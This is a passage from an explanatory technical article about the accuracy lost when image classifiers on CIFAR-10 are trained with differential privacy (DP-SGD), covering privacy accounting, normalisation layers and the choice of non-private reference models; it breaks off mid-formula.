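# The accuracy gap between differentially private and non-private image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and how to measure it

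## CIFAR-10, differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in its input. For a machine-learning model the records are usually the training examples and the result is the finished model, so the limit restricts what somebody holding the model can work out about a single example. Meeting it usually costs accuracy. Researchers who build image classifiers most often measure that cost on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small labelled photographs. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a WRN-40-4 on it with differential privacy and reached 81.4% accuracy at a privacy level of ε = 8. The same architecture exceeds 95% when researchers train it in the ordinary way. (WRN stands for Wide-ResNet, a standard family of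 convolutional networks. This one has 40 layers and a width factor of 4.)

On the 10,000 test images, the private classifier makes about 1,860 mistakes and the non-private one fewer than 500. The size of the accuracy gap also depends heavily on the conditions. De and colleagues reached only 56.8% at the stricter level ε = 1, but 96.7% at ε = 8 with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger public image collection. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing what the dataset contains, what ε limits, and how the training procedure enforces that limit.

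### The dataset

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Its makers took the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, paid students to label them, and published the set in 2009. The standard split uses 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier assigns one of the ten labels to each image, and its test accuracy is the share of the test images it labels correctly. Random guessing scores about 10%, and one percentage point equals 100 test images.

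The images in CIFAR-10 are not sensitive, but privacy researchers treat each one used for training as if it were a confidential record, such as a patient's scan, and measure how much accuracy they lose by protecting it. De and colleagues (2022) cite work by Balle and colleagues (2022) in which powerful attackers reconstructed training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

CIFAR-10's photographs of everyday objects may be a poor stand-in for the data that people want to protect. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds chest X-rays and retinal images to its proposed benchmarks. It still recommends keeping CIFAR-10 for models that learn without any outside images, because so many people have trained ordinary models on it that one can directly measure how far private training lags. That seems a good reason to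 use CIFAR-10 for comparing methods, but it gives much less reason to expect the same gap on hospital images, which a later section discusses.

### The definition

Write M for the whole randomised training procedure, D for a training set, and D′ for a neighbour of D, meaning a training set that differs from D in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

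Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In other words, changing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. An outcome can be any property of the finished model, such as labelling one picture "frog" with more than 99% confidence. The probabilities come from the randomness in training, chiefly the choice of examples for each batch and the added noise. A procedure with no randomness cannot satisfy the inequality for any useful δ unless it ignores its data, because a single changed record would turn some probability from 0 into 1.

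The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unusual the image that differs between them. It must also hold for any attacker, including, as De and colleagues put it, one who knows the full algorithm, has unlimited computing power and holds any amount of side information about the data.

Differential privacy does not protect general patterns. A model may learn that frogs tend to be green, and anyone may learn this from the model, because it would have learned the same thing without any one frog image. The guarantee also covers only one record, so it is weaker for a person who appears in several training images. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) gives a general conversion for groups of k records, which turns (ε, δ) into (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). For two images and δ = 10^-5, ε = 1 becomes (2, 0.00015), which is still a respectable guarantee. With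 ε = 8, the new δ is far above 1, so the conversion gives no guarantee, though an analysis made for the pair from the start might do better.

"Differs in one record" can mean either that one dataset has an extra record or that one record has a different value. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the guarantee under the second definition as roughly twice as strong for the same ε. The section on comparing guarantees covers this difference.

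### What ε = 1, 3 and 8 allow

Mokhtari and colleagues propose that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, to avoid arguments about whether 90% accuracy at one value is better than 95% at another. Because ε is an exponent in the definition of differential privacy, the privacy guarantees at these values differ more than the values themselves.

The table shows what the inequality permits for an attacker trying to decide whether a particular image was in the training set. The third column assumes the attacker starts at even odds and leaves out δ, whose effect would not be visible. The fourth gives the highest possible chance of detecting the image when it was present, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand when it was absent.

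| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A guarantee of ε = 1 limits the attacker to a weak guess, while ε = 8 allows near-certainty. Ponomareva and colleagues note that people typically choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics, but deep learning practitioners have settled for values up to about 10.

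People usually defend these larger values by arguing that real attacks fall well short of the bound, and De and colleagues have some evidence for this. They made detection easy by using a small network, the MNIST handwritten digits, and one extra blank image, which they had found easier to detect than noise or a mislabelled digit. They trained 500,000 models with the blank image and 500,000 without, then tried to tell the two groups apart using each model's loss on that image. With 60,000 training images at ε = 8, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.31, against a formal cap of 1.00. At ε = 1, the excess was 0.06, against a cap of 0.46. When they cut the training set to 100 images, the excess at ε = 8 rose to 0.67.

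So the protection at ε = 8 is probably much better than the table suggests, at least on a large training set. But as the experimenters point out, a failed attack doesn't rule out that a stronger one would succeed, and they did not attack a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. The only proven guarantee for a private CIFAR-10 result at ε = 8 is the one in the bottom row of the table.

The other parameter, δ, is the amount by which a probability may exceed the limit set by the factor e^ε. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain this with a worst case in which the procedure has, for each record, probability δ of producing an output that could not occur without that record. An attacker who sees such an output knows for certain that the record was in the data. The expected number of records identified this way is δn, which is far below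 one if δ is far below 1/n.

For CIFAR-10, 1/n is 1/50,000, or 2 × 10^-5, and almost everyone uses δ = 10^-5. Mokhtari and colleagues state the underlying rule as the largest power of ten that is at most 1/n. This δ is below 1/n but not "far below" it, since δn is 0.5. That would matter in the worst case, but in practice the Gaussian noise in the training method below does not produce such catastrophic outputs. Where the bound for one ε fails, a bound with a somewhat larger ε still holds. Mokhtari and colleagues add that changing δ a lot often has little effect on ε, so a reader can mostly treat 10^-5 as a convention and focus on ε.

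### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. The program picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in weight space in which the error on those examples rises fastest), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. This procedure doesn't limit the influence of any one example, so an unusual photograph can produce a very large gradient and change the weights substantially.

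DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes two things. It shortens every example's gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, and it adds random noise to the sum. In full, a step goes as follows. The program samples a batch, including each of the N training examples independently with probability q = B/N, so that B is the expected batch size. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch. It clips each one, adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by B, and takes a step of size η:

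w_new = w − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + σC·ξ ], where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here w is the vector of weights, ‖g‖ is the length of g, σ is the noise multiplier, and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal draws, one per weight.

A network with two weights and a batch of three images is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let C = 1.

| Image | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
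| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The second gradient was already short enough, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (0.1, 1.0). Without clipping, the sum would have been (1.7, 4.8), nearly all of it from image 1. Suppose σ = 1 and the noise drawn is (0.7, −0.4). The noisy sum is then (0.8, 0.6), and dividing by B = 3 gives (0.27, 0.20). With η = 0.3 and weights at (1, 1), the new weights are (0.92, 0.94). Clipping changed the step's direction from that of the true average gradient, and the noise changed it again. Most of the lost accuracy comes from these two operations, and a later section separates their effects.

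Removing image 1 from the batch shows how clipping and noise protect it. The clipped sum moves from (0.1, 1.0) to (−0.5, 0.2), a distance of exactly 1. No image could move it further, because no clipped gradient is longer than C. Suppose an attacker knows the other two images and observes the noisy sum (0.8, 0.6). Its squared distance is 0.65 from the sum with image 1 and 1.85 from the sum without it. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the observed sum is therefore e^((1.85 − 0.65)/2) = e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely if image 1 was in the batch, which gives the attacker only weak evidence that it was.

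That factor of 1.8 is the same kind of quantity as e^ε in the definition, but it depends on the noise drawn. If the noise had landed three standard deviations out in the direction of image 1's gradient, the ratio would have been e^3.5, or about 33. Rarer draws, farther out in that direction, give even larger ratios. No finite factor covers all of them, which is why Gaussian noise needs a δ.

### From one step to a whole run

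Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each leaks a little more about the same images. Composition is how these privacy losses accumulate. Under the simplest composition rule, a sequence of procedures with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁), (ε₂, δ₂) and so on has a joint guarantee equal to the sum of the ε's and the sum of the δ's. This rule is correct but very pessimistic. To fit 2,000 steps into ε = 8, it would allow each step an ε of only 0.004.

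It is pessimistic because it assumes the worst at every step. In a real run some draws of the noise point towards the presence of image 1 and others away from it, so part of the evidence cancels. Random sampling helps as well, since most steps may not use a given image at all and the attacker cannot tell which ones did. Ponomareva and colleagues give an approximate form for the total after k steps,

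ε ≈ A·q√k/σ + B′·kq²/σ²

where A and B′ vary only slowly with the settings. When the noise is large relative to the sampling rate, the first term dominates and ε grows with the square root of the number of steps.

A privacy accountant is the program that does this calculation properly. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and δ, and returns an upper bound on ε. One can also run it backwards, fixing ε and solving for one of the others. Opacus, an open-source library from Meta for private training in PyTorch, does this in its own CIFAR-10 tutorial, *Building an Image Classifier with Differential Privacy*. The tutorial's code requests ε = 50 over 20 passes through the data, and the accountant finds σ = 0.39. The log makes composition visible: ε stands at 13.64 during the first pass, 17.68 during the second and 47.21 during the last. Twenty copies of the first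 figure would add up to 273. (The code prints partway through each pass, so the finished model's ε is a little above the 47.21 in the tutorial's closing table. With e^47 around 10^20, it hardly matters.)

The 81.4% result from De and colleagues illustrates privacy accounting at ε = 8, a level of privacy that people do defend. They used σ = 9.4, batches of 16,384 images and 2,000 steps, which gives a sampling rate of about 0.33 and places each training image in about 655 batches over the run. To meet the stricter budget of ε = 1 with the same batch size, they added more noise per step, raising σ to 40, and stopped after 906 steps.

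The accountant doesn't take the clipping norm C as an input. The noise has standard deviation σC, so a larger C permits larger gradients but adds proportionally more noise, and the privacy stays the same. Ponomareva and colleagues warn against confusing the noise multiplier σ with the actual standard deviation of the noise, which some papers also call σ. With C = 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 1, such a paper would report σ = 0.1, and entering that into an accountant would give a badly wrong ε.

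Once the noisy gradients are private, anything computed from them alone is also private, with no additional privacy loss. This property, called post-processing, extends the guarantee from the gradients to the weights. It also lets a developer average the weights from different steps, or publish every intermediate model along with the last, within the same privacy budget. The guarantee depends on training matching the accountant's assumptions, but many programs shuffle the data where the proof requires random sampling. Accountants also differ in how tight their bounds are. The section on comparing guarantees examines both issues.

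### Why batch normalisation has to go

The argument above assumes that removing an image changes the clipped sum by at most C. Batch normalisation, a layer in most standard vision networks, including the original Wide-ResNets, violates this assumption.

During training, a batch normalisation layer takes the values that one channel of the network produces across the whole batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If three images produce the values 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the second image's normalised value is 0. If a different third image produces 30 instead of 6, the mean becomes 12, the standard deviation becomes about 12.8, and the second image's normalised value becomes −0.63. Replacing the third image has therefore changed the second image's gradient.

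With batch normalisation, clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but it no longer limits one image's influence on their sum to C, because that image can alter every gradient in the batch. With C = 1 and a batch of 16,384, removing an image takes away a vector of length up to 1 and could, in the worst case, reverse each of the other 16,383 gradients, changing each by up to 2. The sum could then move by 32,767, while the privacy accounting allows for only 1. No real image would have an effect close to this, but the guarantee must hold in the worst case, so the proof fails. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) also attributes the failure to the dependence that batch normalisation introduces among the clipped gradients.

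Ponomareva and colleagues describe two ways to keep batch normalisation. One is to compute the means and variances on public images mixed into the batch (one group used CIFAR-100, a sister dataset, for CIFAR-10). The other is to clip and add noise to the batch statistics themselves and count that towards the privacy budget. Most people instead replace the layer with group normalisation, which divides the channels of a single image into groups and normalises within each group. No image's values then depend on any other image, so the original privacy argument still holds. De and colleagues used 16 groups throughout their Wide-ResNets, and the CIFAR-10 networks in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still use group normalisation, with up to 32 groups. Opacus rejects models that contain batch normalisation and has a function that replaces those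 layers automatically.

Normalisation can cause a smaller leak of the same kind. Before training, most pipelines subtract the dataset's average colour and divide by its standard deviation, and both values come from the training images. The Opacus tutorial treats them as known, with a comment that they could be computed using a modest amount of the privacy budget. This is harmless for CIFAR-10, whose averages are public, but a hospital training on its own scans would have to use some of its privacy budget to compute these values.

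The swap also complicates the comparison between the two accuracies given at the start. The Wide-ResNet that exceeds 95% uses batch normalisation and the one that reached 81.4% uses group normalisation, so the models differ in their normalisation layers as well as in whether they were trained privately.

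## Defining the gap and choosing the non-private reference

The accuracy gap is the non-private model's accuracy minus the private model's, so it depends on both models equally. The two models can differ in more than privacy, and normalisation layers are only one example. At ε = 8, De and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4, a 16-layer version of the network described above, to 79.5% accuracy. The gap is 9.4, about 14.5 or 20.0 percentage points, depending on which published non-private accuracy is the reference. All three gaps are legitimate, but they measure different things, and authors don't always state which one they are reporting.

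### Four measures of the loss

Let A_priv be the private model's test accuracy and A_ref the reference model's, both in percent. Researchers state the loss in four ways.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy gap | A_ref − A_priv | How many more images in every hundred does the private model get wrong? |
| Relative accuracy loss | 1 − A_priv / A_ref | What share of the reference's accuracy has gone? |
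| Error ratio | (100 − A_priv) / (100 − A_ref) | How many times as many mistakes does the private model make? |
| ε at a fixed accuracy | smallest ε at which A_priv reaches a target | How weak must the guarantee be to get the accuracy I need? |

The gap in percentage points is the simplest of these measures. Gaps in points also add, so if one model is 5 points behind a second, which is 6 points behind a third, the first is 11 points behind the third. This makes points the natural unit for splitting a loss into causes, as a later section does. Their weakness is that the effect of a one-point drop on the number of mistakes depends on the starting accuracy. Falling from 99% to 98% doubles the number of mistakes, while falling from 60% to 59% increases it by 2.5%.

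Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, divide the gap by the reference accuracy. Their "accuracy loss" is 1 minus the ratio of private to non-private accuracy, so zero means no loss. One of their experiments shows why this might be useful. They trained a small network on 10,000 images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, after compressing each image to 50 numbers. Without privacy, the network labelled every training image correctly but only 16.8% of the test images. At ε = 100, with the tighter accounting methods, the accuracy loss was about 0.24, which puts the private model's accuracy near 12.8%.

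The gap of 4 points looks excellent, and the private model makes only about 5% more mistakes than the reference. But it has lost roughly a quarter of the reference's accuracy, which was already low. Relative loss is the most informative of these three measures, but none of them shows that the reference was poor, so readers also need its accuracy of 16.8%.

Relative loss stays below 100% even when a private model has learned nothing, because guessing on CIFAR-10 still scores 10%. Such a model has a relative loss of 89% against a 94% reference and 86% against a 70% reference.

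That ceiling can be used to check published tables. *DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares twelve private training algorithms and defines "utility loss" by the same formula as Jayaraman and Evans. For a small convolutional network with hand-designed image features, at ε = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, it reports a utility loss of 90.06%. A model trained with that much noise is probably guessing, but a guessing model would have a utility loss of 85.6% against the paper's 69.50% reference accuracy for that network, and 88% against its best CIFAR-10 reference. The printed figure is what one gets by subtracting an accuracy of about 10% from 100%.

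So that row probably holds plain error rates, despite the formula in the text. At ε = 4, its 48.67% means an accuracy of 51.3% if it is an error rate, but 35.7% if it is a relative loss. Anyone reusing such figures should go back to the accuracies.

The percent sign causes a milder version of the same problem, because it can mean either percentage points or relative loss. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) trained a WRN-16-4 that started from features learned on computer-generated images. It scored 85.26% at ε = 8 and 91.69% without noise, and they describe the gap as about 6%. The difference is 6.4 points, while the relative loss is 7.0%. These are close enough that nobody will be misled, but the two measures can differ widely when the reference is weak.

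Error ratios matter most on easy tasks, where a small gap in accuracy can be a large relative increase in mistakes. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) trained linear classifiers on image features from a ScatterNet, a fixed set of wavelet filters that aren't learned from data. At ε = 3, they reached 98.7% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits, against 99.3% without privacy, and 67.0% on CIFAR-10, against 71.1%. The gap is smaller on MNIST (0.6 points) than on CIFAR-10 (4.1 points), but the private model makes 1.9 times as many mistakes as its non-private reference on MNIST and only 1.1 times as many on CIFAR-10.

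Whether the gap or the ratio is more useful depends on the purpose. The gap is better for a team budgeting for mistakes that each cost a fixed amount. The ratio is better for judging whether private training has caught up on an easy task, because nearly every gap looks small at 99% accuracy.

### Measuring the loss in ε

The remaining measure is how much privacy must be given up to reach a fixed accuracy, which requires no non-private reference. The best end-to-end convolutional network that Tramèr and Boneh knew of had scored 66.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53. Their linear ScatterNet classifier matched this at ε = 2.6. They express the improvement as a factor of e^4.9, or about 134, which is the change in the e^ε factor in the definition of differential privacy. Dividing 7.53 by 2.6 would give a factor of 2.9 and badly understate the improvement.

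Tang and colleagues also use this measure, and report that their method lowers the ε needed for 80% accuracy from 6 to 3. (Their average at ε = 3 is 79.99%.) Comparing results on the same architecture avoids confounding from differences between networks. With a WRN-16-4, De and colleagues reached 77.0% at ε = 6, and Tang and colleagues reached 77.25% at ε = 2.

This measure suits somebody with a hard accuracy requirement, but the answer depends heavily on the target. With a small convolutional network on top of the ScatterNet, Tramèr and Boneh got 60.3% at ε = 1, where the WRN-16-4 got 56.8%, so the ScatterNet reaches a target of 60% at a lower ε. It can't reach 75% at any ε, because it gets only 73.8% even without privacy, whereas the WRN-16-4 reaches 75% between ε = 4 and ε = 6. The measure also requires runs at several privacy levels, and its result depends on how ε is computed, which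 is disputed.

If every private model is compared with the same reference, the other three measures (the gap, the relative loss and the error ratio) all fall as private accuracy rises, so they rank the models in the same order as private accuracy does. Their rankings can differ only when the models have different references. Most of the confusion in published comparisons therefore comes from the reference rather than the formula.

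### Three reference models

The *ordinary reference* is the same architecture trained by its usual non-private recipe. For the Wide-ResNets, De and colleagues cite accuracies above 94% for the WRN-16-4 and above 95% for the WRN-40-4, taken from the 2016 paper by Zagoruyko and Komodakis that introduced these networks. Because "above 94%" is a lower bound, a gap computed from 94% is slightly too small. The usual recipe includes batch normalisation and regularisation such as weight decay, which De and colleagues dropped for private training.

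Some researchers instead run the private recipe's settings with both clipping and noise switched off, but this can put the non-private model at a disadvantage. Tramèr and Boneh left out data augmentation and weight decay because their private models all underfit the training data and so had no overfitting to prevent. They also trained their non-private reference for an end-to-end network without explicit regularisation, and it scored 80.0%. A network that can memorise its training images usually benefits from regularisation, so this reference is probably too low, and the gap measured from it too small.

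Wei and colleagues used the same approach, training each reference with the private model's hyperparameters and with group normalisation. Their CIFAR-10 references range from 66.56% for a 20-layer residual network to 83.52% for an Inception network. These accuracies are low partly because of the settings and partly because they split each dataset into four disjoint parts to run privacy attacks, so each model trained on only a share of the images. The private WRN-16-4 of De and colleagues, trained on all 50,000 training images, beats the 66.56% reference at ε = 3. A utility loss measured from such a baseline may be useful for comparing algorithms within the benchmark, but it doesn't measure the loss on the full dataset.

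The *clipped, noise-free reference* is the private recipe run with clipping but without noise. Tang and colleagues report 88.9% accuracy for the WRN-16-4 in this setting. They label the column ε = ∞, as many people do, and explain in a footnote that the gradients are still clipped. The label is formally correct, since clipping without noise provides no privacy guarantee, but readers can easily mistake it for ordinary training, which gives the WRN-16-4 at least 5 points higher accuracy.

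Other researchers use ε = ∞ for runs without clipping, or don't say whether they clipped. Tang and colleagues put an asterisk on earlier results where they could not tell, including the ScatterNet's 73.8%. In the appendix to Tramèr and Boneh's paper, the linear ScatterNet classifier's 71.1% also appears as the best accuracy in a comparison of normalisation methods, where they trained the models using DP-SGD with zero noise. So they probably clipped gradients for the linear reference, and may well have done so for the 73.8% too.

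"The private recipe without noise" also does not specify a learning rate, and the choice can remove most of the gap. Tramèr and Boneh trained models on CIFAR-10 with and without noise at two learning rates, clipping gradients in every run. At the high rate, which was near the best for noise-free training, the models learned quickly without noise and very badly with it. At the low rate, which was one sixteenth as large and near the best for noisy training, they converged similarly with or without noise.

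Somebody who takes a well-tuned private run, sets σ to zero and changes nothing else may therefore get a reference hardly better than the private model. The resulting gap would be close to nothing, and it would mean only that the low learning rate had already slowed the reference down. A noise-free reference needs its own learning rate, and preferably its own number of steps, since no privacy budget forces it to stop. (The section on tuning returns to this.)

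The *best-available reference* is the most accurate non-private model of any kind for the task. Tang and colleagues cite 99.5%, from the 2021 paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that introduced the vision transformer, a different architecture pretrained on a far larger image collection. The 99.5% figure should carry its date because later models may surpass it, though by no more than half a point. With a private accuracy of 79.5%, the gap to the best-available reference must therefore lie between 20.0 and 20.5 points. The error ratio changes much more, from 41 against a 99.5% reference to 68 against a 99.7% one.

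Comparing a pretrained reference with a private model trained from scratch mixes the accuracy lost to privacy with the accuracy gained from outside images. If we restrict the reference to models trained from scratch, the ordinary WRN-40-4 puts the reference accuracy at 95% or higher, so the gap for the 79.5% model is at least 15.5 points. References for private models that also use public data are discussed separately later.

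### One private result against all three

With the WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 and its 79.5% accuracy, the measures come out as follows.

| Reference | Its accuracy | Gap | Relative loss | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped, noise-free | 88.9% | 9.4 points | 10.6% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | about 94% | 14.5 points | 15.4% | 3.4 |
| Best-available (2021) | 99.5% | 20.0 points | 20.1% | 41 |

Every row uses the same private model, but changing the reference doubles the gap and the relative loss and multiplies the error ratio by 22. A reader who sees "1.8 times as many errors" for one method and "41 times" for another could easily conclude that one of them is broken.

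The 20.0-point gap is the sum of three smaller gaps. The private model is 9.4 points below the same recipe without noise. That recipe is 5.1 points below ordinary training of the same architecture, a difference that covers clipping and all the other changes that come with a private recipe. An ordinary WRN-16-4 is in turn 5.5 points below a large pretrained transformer. This last gap isn't due to privacy, because neither model was trained privately, so quoting 20 points as the accuracy lost to differential privacy overstates the loss by at least a quarter. Using the transformer as the reference also produces some of the very large gaps that are reported. At ε = 1, the WRN-16-4's accuracy of 56.8% is 42.7 points below the transformer's 99.5%, but 32.1 points below its own noise-free accuracy.

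The error ratio is sensitive to small differences in the reference accuracy, even when everybody agrees on which reference to use. A model reported as "above 94%" could have scored 94.8%. Using 94.8% instead of 94% increases the gap only slightly, from 14.5 to 15.3 points, but raises the ratio from 3.4 to 3.9.

The private accuracy needs checking too. De and colleagues give 78.7% in their text for a WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 with batches of 4,096 images, but 79.5% in their results table, and Tang and colleagues copied the table's figure. The 0.8-point difference is close to the standard deviation across De and colleagues' five runs (0.7 points), so the two figures may simply come from different sets of runs. Tang and colleagues make a clearer error in an appendix, where they list the WRN-16-4 result at ε = 6 as 71.0%. De and colleagues reported 77.0%, which Tang and colleagues print correctly in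 their main comparison. Using the appendix figure would inflate the gap to the noise-free reference from 11.9 points to 17.9.

De and colleagues give two non-private references for their best ImageNet result, 86.7% at ε = 8, which they reached by privately fine-tuning a pretrained network. The abstract compares this with the best non-private accuracy at the time, 91.0%, a gap of 4.3 points. Later in the paper, they report that the same pretrained network reached 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy, a gap of 1.8 points. The smaller gap is closer to the accuracy lost to privacy, because both models start from the same pretrained network.

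### Small gaps from weak models

Measuring a private model against its own non-private version is a controlled comparison for a single architecture. Across architectures, though, a model can show a smaller gap just because its non-private version is less accurate. The table has four models at ε = 3, three from Tramèr and Boneh and the WRN-16-4 from De and colleagues. The WRN-16-4's own reference is the version trained with clipping but no noise, and the other three use the non-private accuracies that Tramèr and Boneh report.

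| Model at ε = 3 | Private accuracy | Own reference | Gap to own reference | Gap to 94% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScatterNet, linear classifier | 67.0% | 71.1% | 4.1 points | 27.0 points |
| ScatterNet, small convolutional network | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 24.7 points |
| End-to-end convolutional network | 59.2% | 80.0% | 20.8 points | 34.8 points |
| WRN-16-4 | 69.2% | 88.9% | 19.7 points | 24.8 points |

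The second and fourth models are almost equally accurate, but the ScatterNet has a gap of 4.5 points and the other a gap of 19.7, because the ScatterNet reaches only about 73.8% without privacy. The relative losses (6.1% and 22.2%) and the error ratios (1.2 and 2.8) also differ widely, since they use the same references. The linear classifier has the smallest gap but is less accurate than either model.

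The own-reference gap can be zero even for a useless classifier. A program that ignores its training data and labels every picture "frog" scores 10% with or without privacy, and it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.

Tramèr and Boneh's small convolutional network on ScatterNet features reaches 69.3% with privacy and 73.8% without, a gap of 4.5 points. Their linear classifier on the same features reaches 67.0% with privacy and 71% without, a gap of 4.1 points. De and colleagues attribute the 69.3% to linear models and remark elsewhere that the model only reaches 71% without privacy. Pairing those two figures makes the ScatterNet's gap look even smaller, at under two points. Tang and colleagues correctly pair 69.3% with 73.8%.

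The own-reference gap is more useful for judging a method's potential than its present quality, because it shows how much accuracy the method could still gain from a larger privacy budget or less noise. Tramèr and Boneh didn't test their ScatterNet classifiers above ε = 3 because the accuracy there was already close to the non-private one. The WRN-16-4 was almost 20 points below its non-private accuracy at ε = 3, and it had gained 10 of those points at ε = 8. The two were about equally accurate at ε = 3, but the WRN-16-4's larger gap made it the better choice for further development.

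Measuring the gap against a model's own noise-free accuracy can also understate progress. Tang and colleagues raised the private accuracy of the WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 from 79.5% to 85.26%, but their better starting features also raised its noise-free accuracy from 88.9% to 91.69%. The gap between the two therefore shrank by only 3 points, from 9.4 to 6.4, which is about half of the private model's gain. Against a fixed reference of 94%, the gap fell by the full 5.8 points, from 14.5 to 8.7.

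The choice of non-private reference affects how much room for improvement CIFAR-10 appears to offer. Tang and colleagues cite their gap of about 6 points as evidence that little room remains, and they encourage a move to CIFAR-100. That is a fair reading of the effect of noise under their recipe. But their model is still at least 8.7 points behind an ordinary WRN-16-4 and 14.2 behind the 2021 record, so a lack of room is not an obvious reason to switch datasets, though there may be other good reasons.

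### Choosing a reference and reporting it

The ordinary reference suits an organisation that already runs a particular network and wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by training it privately. It also suits most readers who want to know how much privacy reduces accuracy. For a standard architecture, other people have usually tuned and published the ordinary accuracy, so someone proposing a private method has little opportunity or temptation to use a weak reference. The resulting gap includes the effect of every change that private training forces on the recipe, such as the switch to group normalisation. A user needs that total, but it doesn't show how much each change contributes.

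A researcher trying to reduce the effect of noise, for instance with better optimisers or larger batches, learns more from the clipped, noise-free reference. It keeps most of the recipe constant and shows how much accuracy eliminating that effect could recover. It should not be the only reference labelled "non-private", because clipping and the other changes to the recipe have already lowered its accuracy.

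Statements about the whole field should use the best available non-private accuracy as the reference. This includes tracking the field's progress, the purpose for which Mokhtari and colleagues want to keep CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a 2016 network would be an odd reference for such statements. The author should also give the record's date and state whether the record-holding model used images from outside CIFAR-10.

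Comparing two private methods doesn't require a non-private reference. Their accuracies at the same ε and δ, under the same rules about data, show which is better as far as a benchmark can. Subtracting both accuracies from a common reference doesn't change the ranking, but subtracting each from its own reference can reverse it.

Whatever the purpose of the comparison, an author should report the private and reference accuracies side by side. The relative loss alone isn't enough to recover them, since a loss of 10% could be a fall from 90% to 81% or from 50% to 45%. With both accuracies, a reader can compute the gap, the relative loss and the error ratio.

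Both recipes belong there as well. The reference recipe should include at least the architecture and its normalisation layers, the number of training images, any augmentation and regularisation, whether the gradients were clipped, and whether the learning rate was tuned separately. An adequate entry for the worked example might read: "WRN-16-4 with group normalisation, trained from scratch on 50,000 images at ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5: 79.5%. Same recipe, clipping but no noise: 88.9%. Usual recipe with batch normalisation, no clipping or noise: above 94%." This still omits how the 88.9% run was tuned, which could change the 9.4-point gap considerably, as the learning-rate experiment shows.

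## Checking that two privacy guarantees are comparable

Two papers can both report an accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5 even though their models offer different amounts of privacy. The papers may have used different accountants, formed their batches differently, or protected different parts of the data. Some of these differences change ε by a few percent, and others more than double it. One 2026 result, presented in its paper as the new state of the art on CIFAR-10, has an error in its privacy proof.

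Most of the checks need only arithmetic and a few settings from the paper. For example, De and colleagues trained a WRN-40-4 to 81.4% accuracy with σ = 9.4, a sampling rate of q = 0.328 and 2,000 steps.

### The accountant

A tighter accountant can lower the reported ε of a finished run without changing the model.

All accountants for DP-SGD use the same likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed updates are if a particular image was in the training set. The moments accountant, published with DP-SGD in 2016, averages a power of this ratio for one step, multiplies the logarithm of that average by the number of steps, and converts the total to an ε. Rényi accountants do essentially the same thing, and recent ones use a tighter conversion. Numerical accountants compute ε from the whole distribution of the ratio, which gives the tightest bound.

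For the fourth power, the contribution of one step is

(1/3) · ln Σₖ C(4,k) · (1 − q)^(4−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), with k running from 0 to 4.

With the WRN-40-4's settings, this is 0.002455 per step, or 4.91 over 2,000 steps. The moments accountant then adds ln(1/δ)/3 = 3.84, for an ε of 8.75. The newer conversion adds 3.09 instead, for an ε of 8.00. This matches the published budget, which De and colleagues computed with a Rényi accountant from the TensorFlow Privacy library.

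There is a shortcut to the numerical answer. The run's privacy loss is a sum of 2,000 small contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian. The whole run therefore reveals about as much as one noisy measurement in which the image's presence shifts the mean by μ standard deviations, where μ ≈ q·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) for T steps. Here μ is 1.56. For such a measurement,

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

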